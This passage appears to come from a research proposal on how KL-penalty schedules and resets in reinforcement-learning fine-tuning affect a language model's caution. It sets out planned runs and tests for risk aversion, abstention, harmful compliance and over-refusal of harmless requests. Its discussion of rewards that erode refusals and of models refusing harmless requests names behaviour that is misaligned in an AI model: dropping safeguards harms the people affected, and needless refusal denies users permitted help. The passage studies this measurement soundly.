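The reward could be the model's actual winnings, with $100 counting as 1. In the $40 question, the sure money would earn 0.4 and the coin flip 0.5 on average, the same gap of 0.1 as in the earlier calculations. With a starting model that gambles 5 percent of the time, five runs could use the same settings as before: a fixed β of 0.1, an adaptive target of 0.5 nats from the starting model, a β lowered from 0.1 to 0.02, five segments with resets at 0.1, and no penalty. A sixth run would fix β at 0.02.

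The sixth run matters because comparing the resets only with a fixed β of 0.1 would confuse the effect of resetting with the effect of letting the model move further. The weaker fixed penalty, the annealed penalty and the resets all have the same predicted end point, so any lasting difference between them would have to come from how training reached it. The predictions apply only if the trainer leaves out GRPO's rescaling of rewards and uses a KL estimate with the correct gradient.

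A second set of runs should use a mathematics reward instead of lottery winnings. Rewarding winnings directly trains the model to be less cautious, whereas any loss of caution under a mathematics reward would be a side effect.

At every checkpoint, the researchers would separately test three kinds of caution: risk aversion, abstention and refusal. The lotteries should include unfamiliar stakes and formats, and some gambles that a sensibly risk-averse model would accept. The abstention questions should include some that the model can answer, because a model that always says "I don't know" isn't well calibrated. The refusal test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers would also record the KL from the starting model on each set, including in the runs with resets.

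The tests would have to be larger than usual to catch rare failures. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 1 to 3 percent, a test needs about 770 independent responses from each of the two models. Elcock and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and 250 questions about made-up things.

The runs would also have to be longer, because that study's mathematics runs lasted only 150 steps and would end before the first reset on either DeepSeek's 400-step schedule or the 200-step schedule that Ackermann and colleagues used. Each schedule would need several random seeds, because win rates varied widely when Ackermann and colleagues repeated their process.

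The most useful comparison would be between checkpoints that earn the same reward. If the weaker fixed penalty, annealing and resets produce equally cautious models at that reward, a developer can choose among them for speed or stability. If one of them reduces refusals or abstentions more than the others, its schedule affects caution beyond how far it lets the model move.
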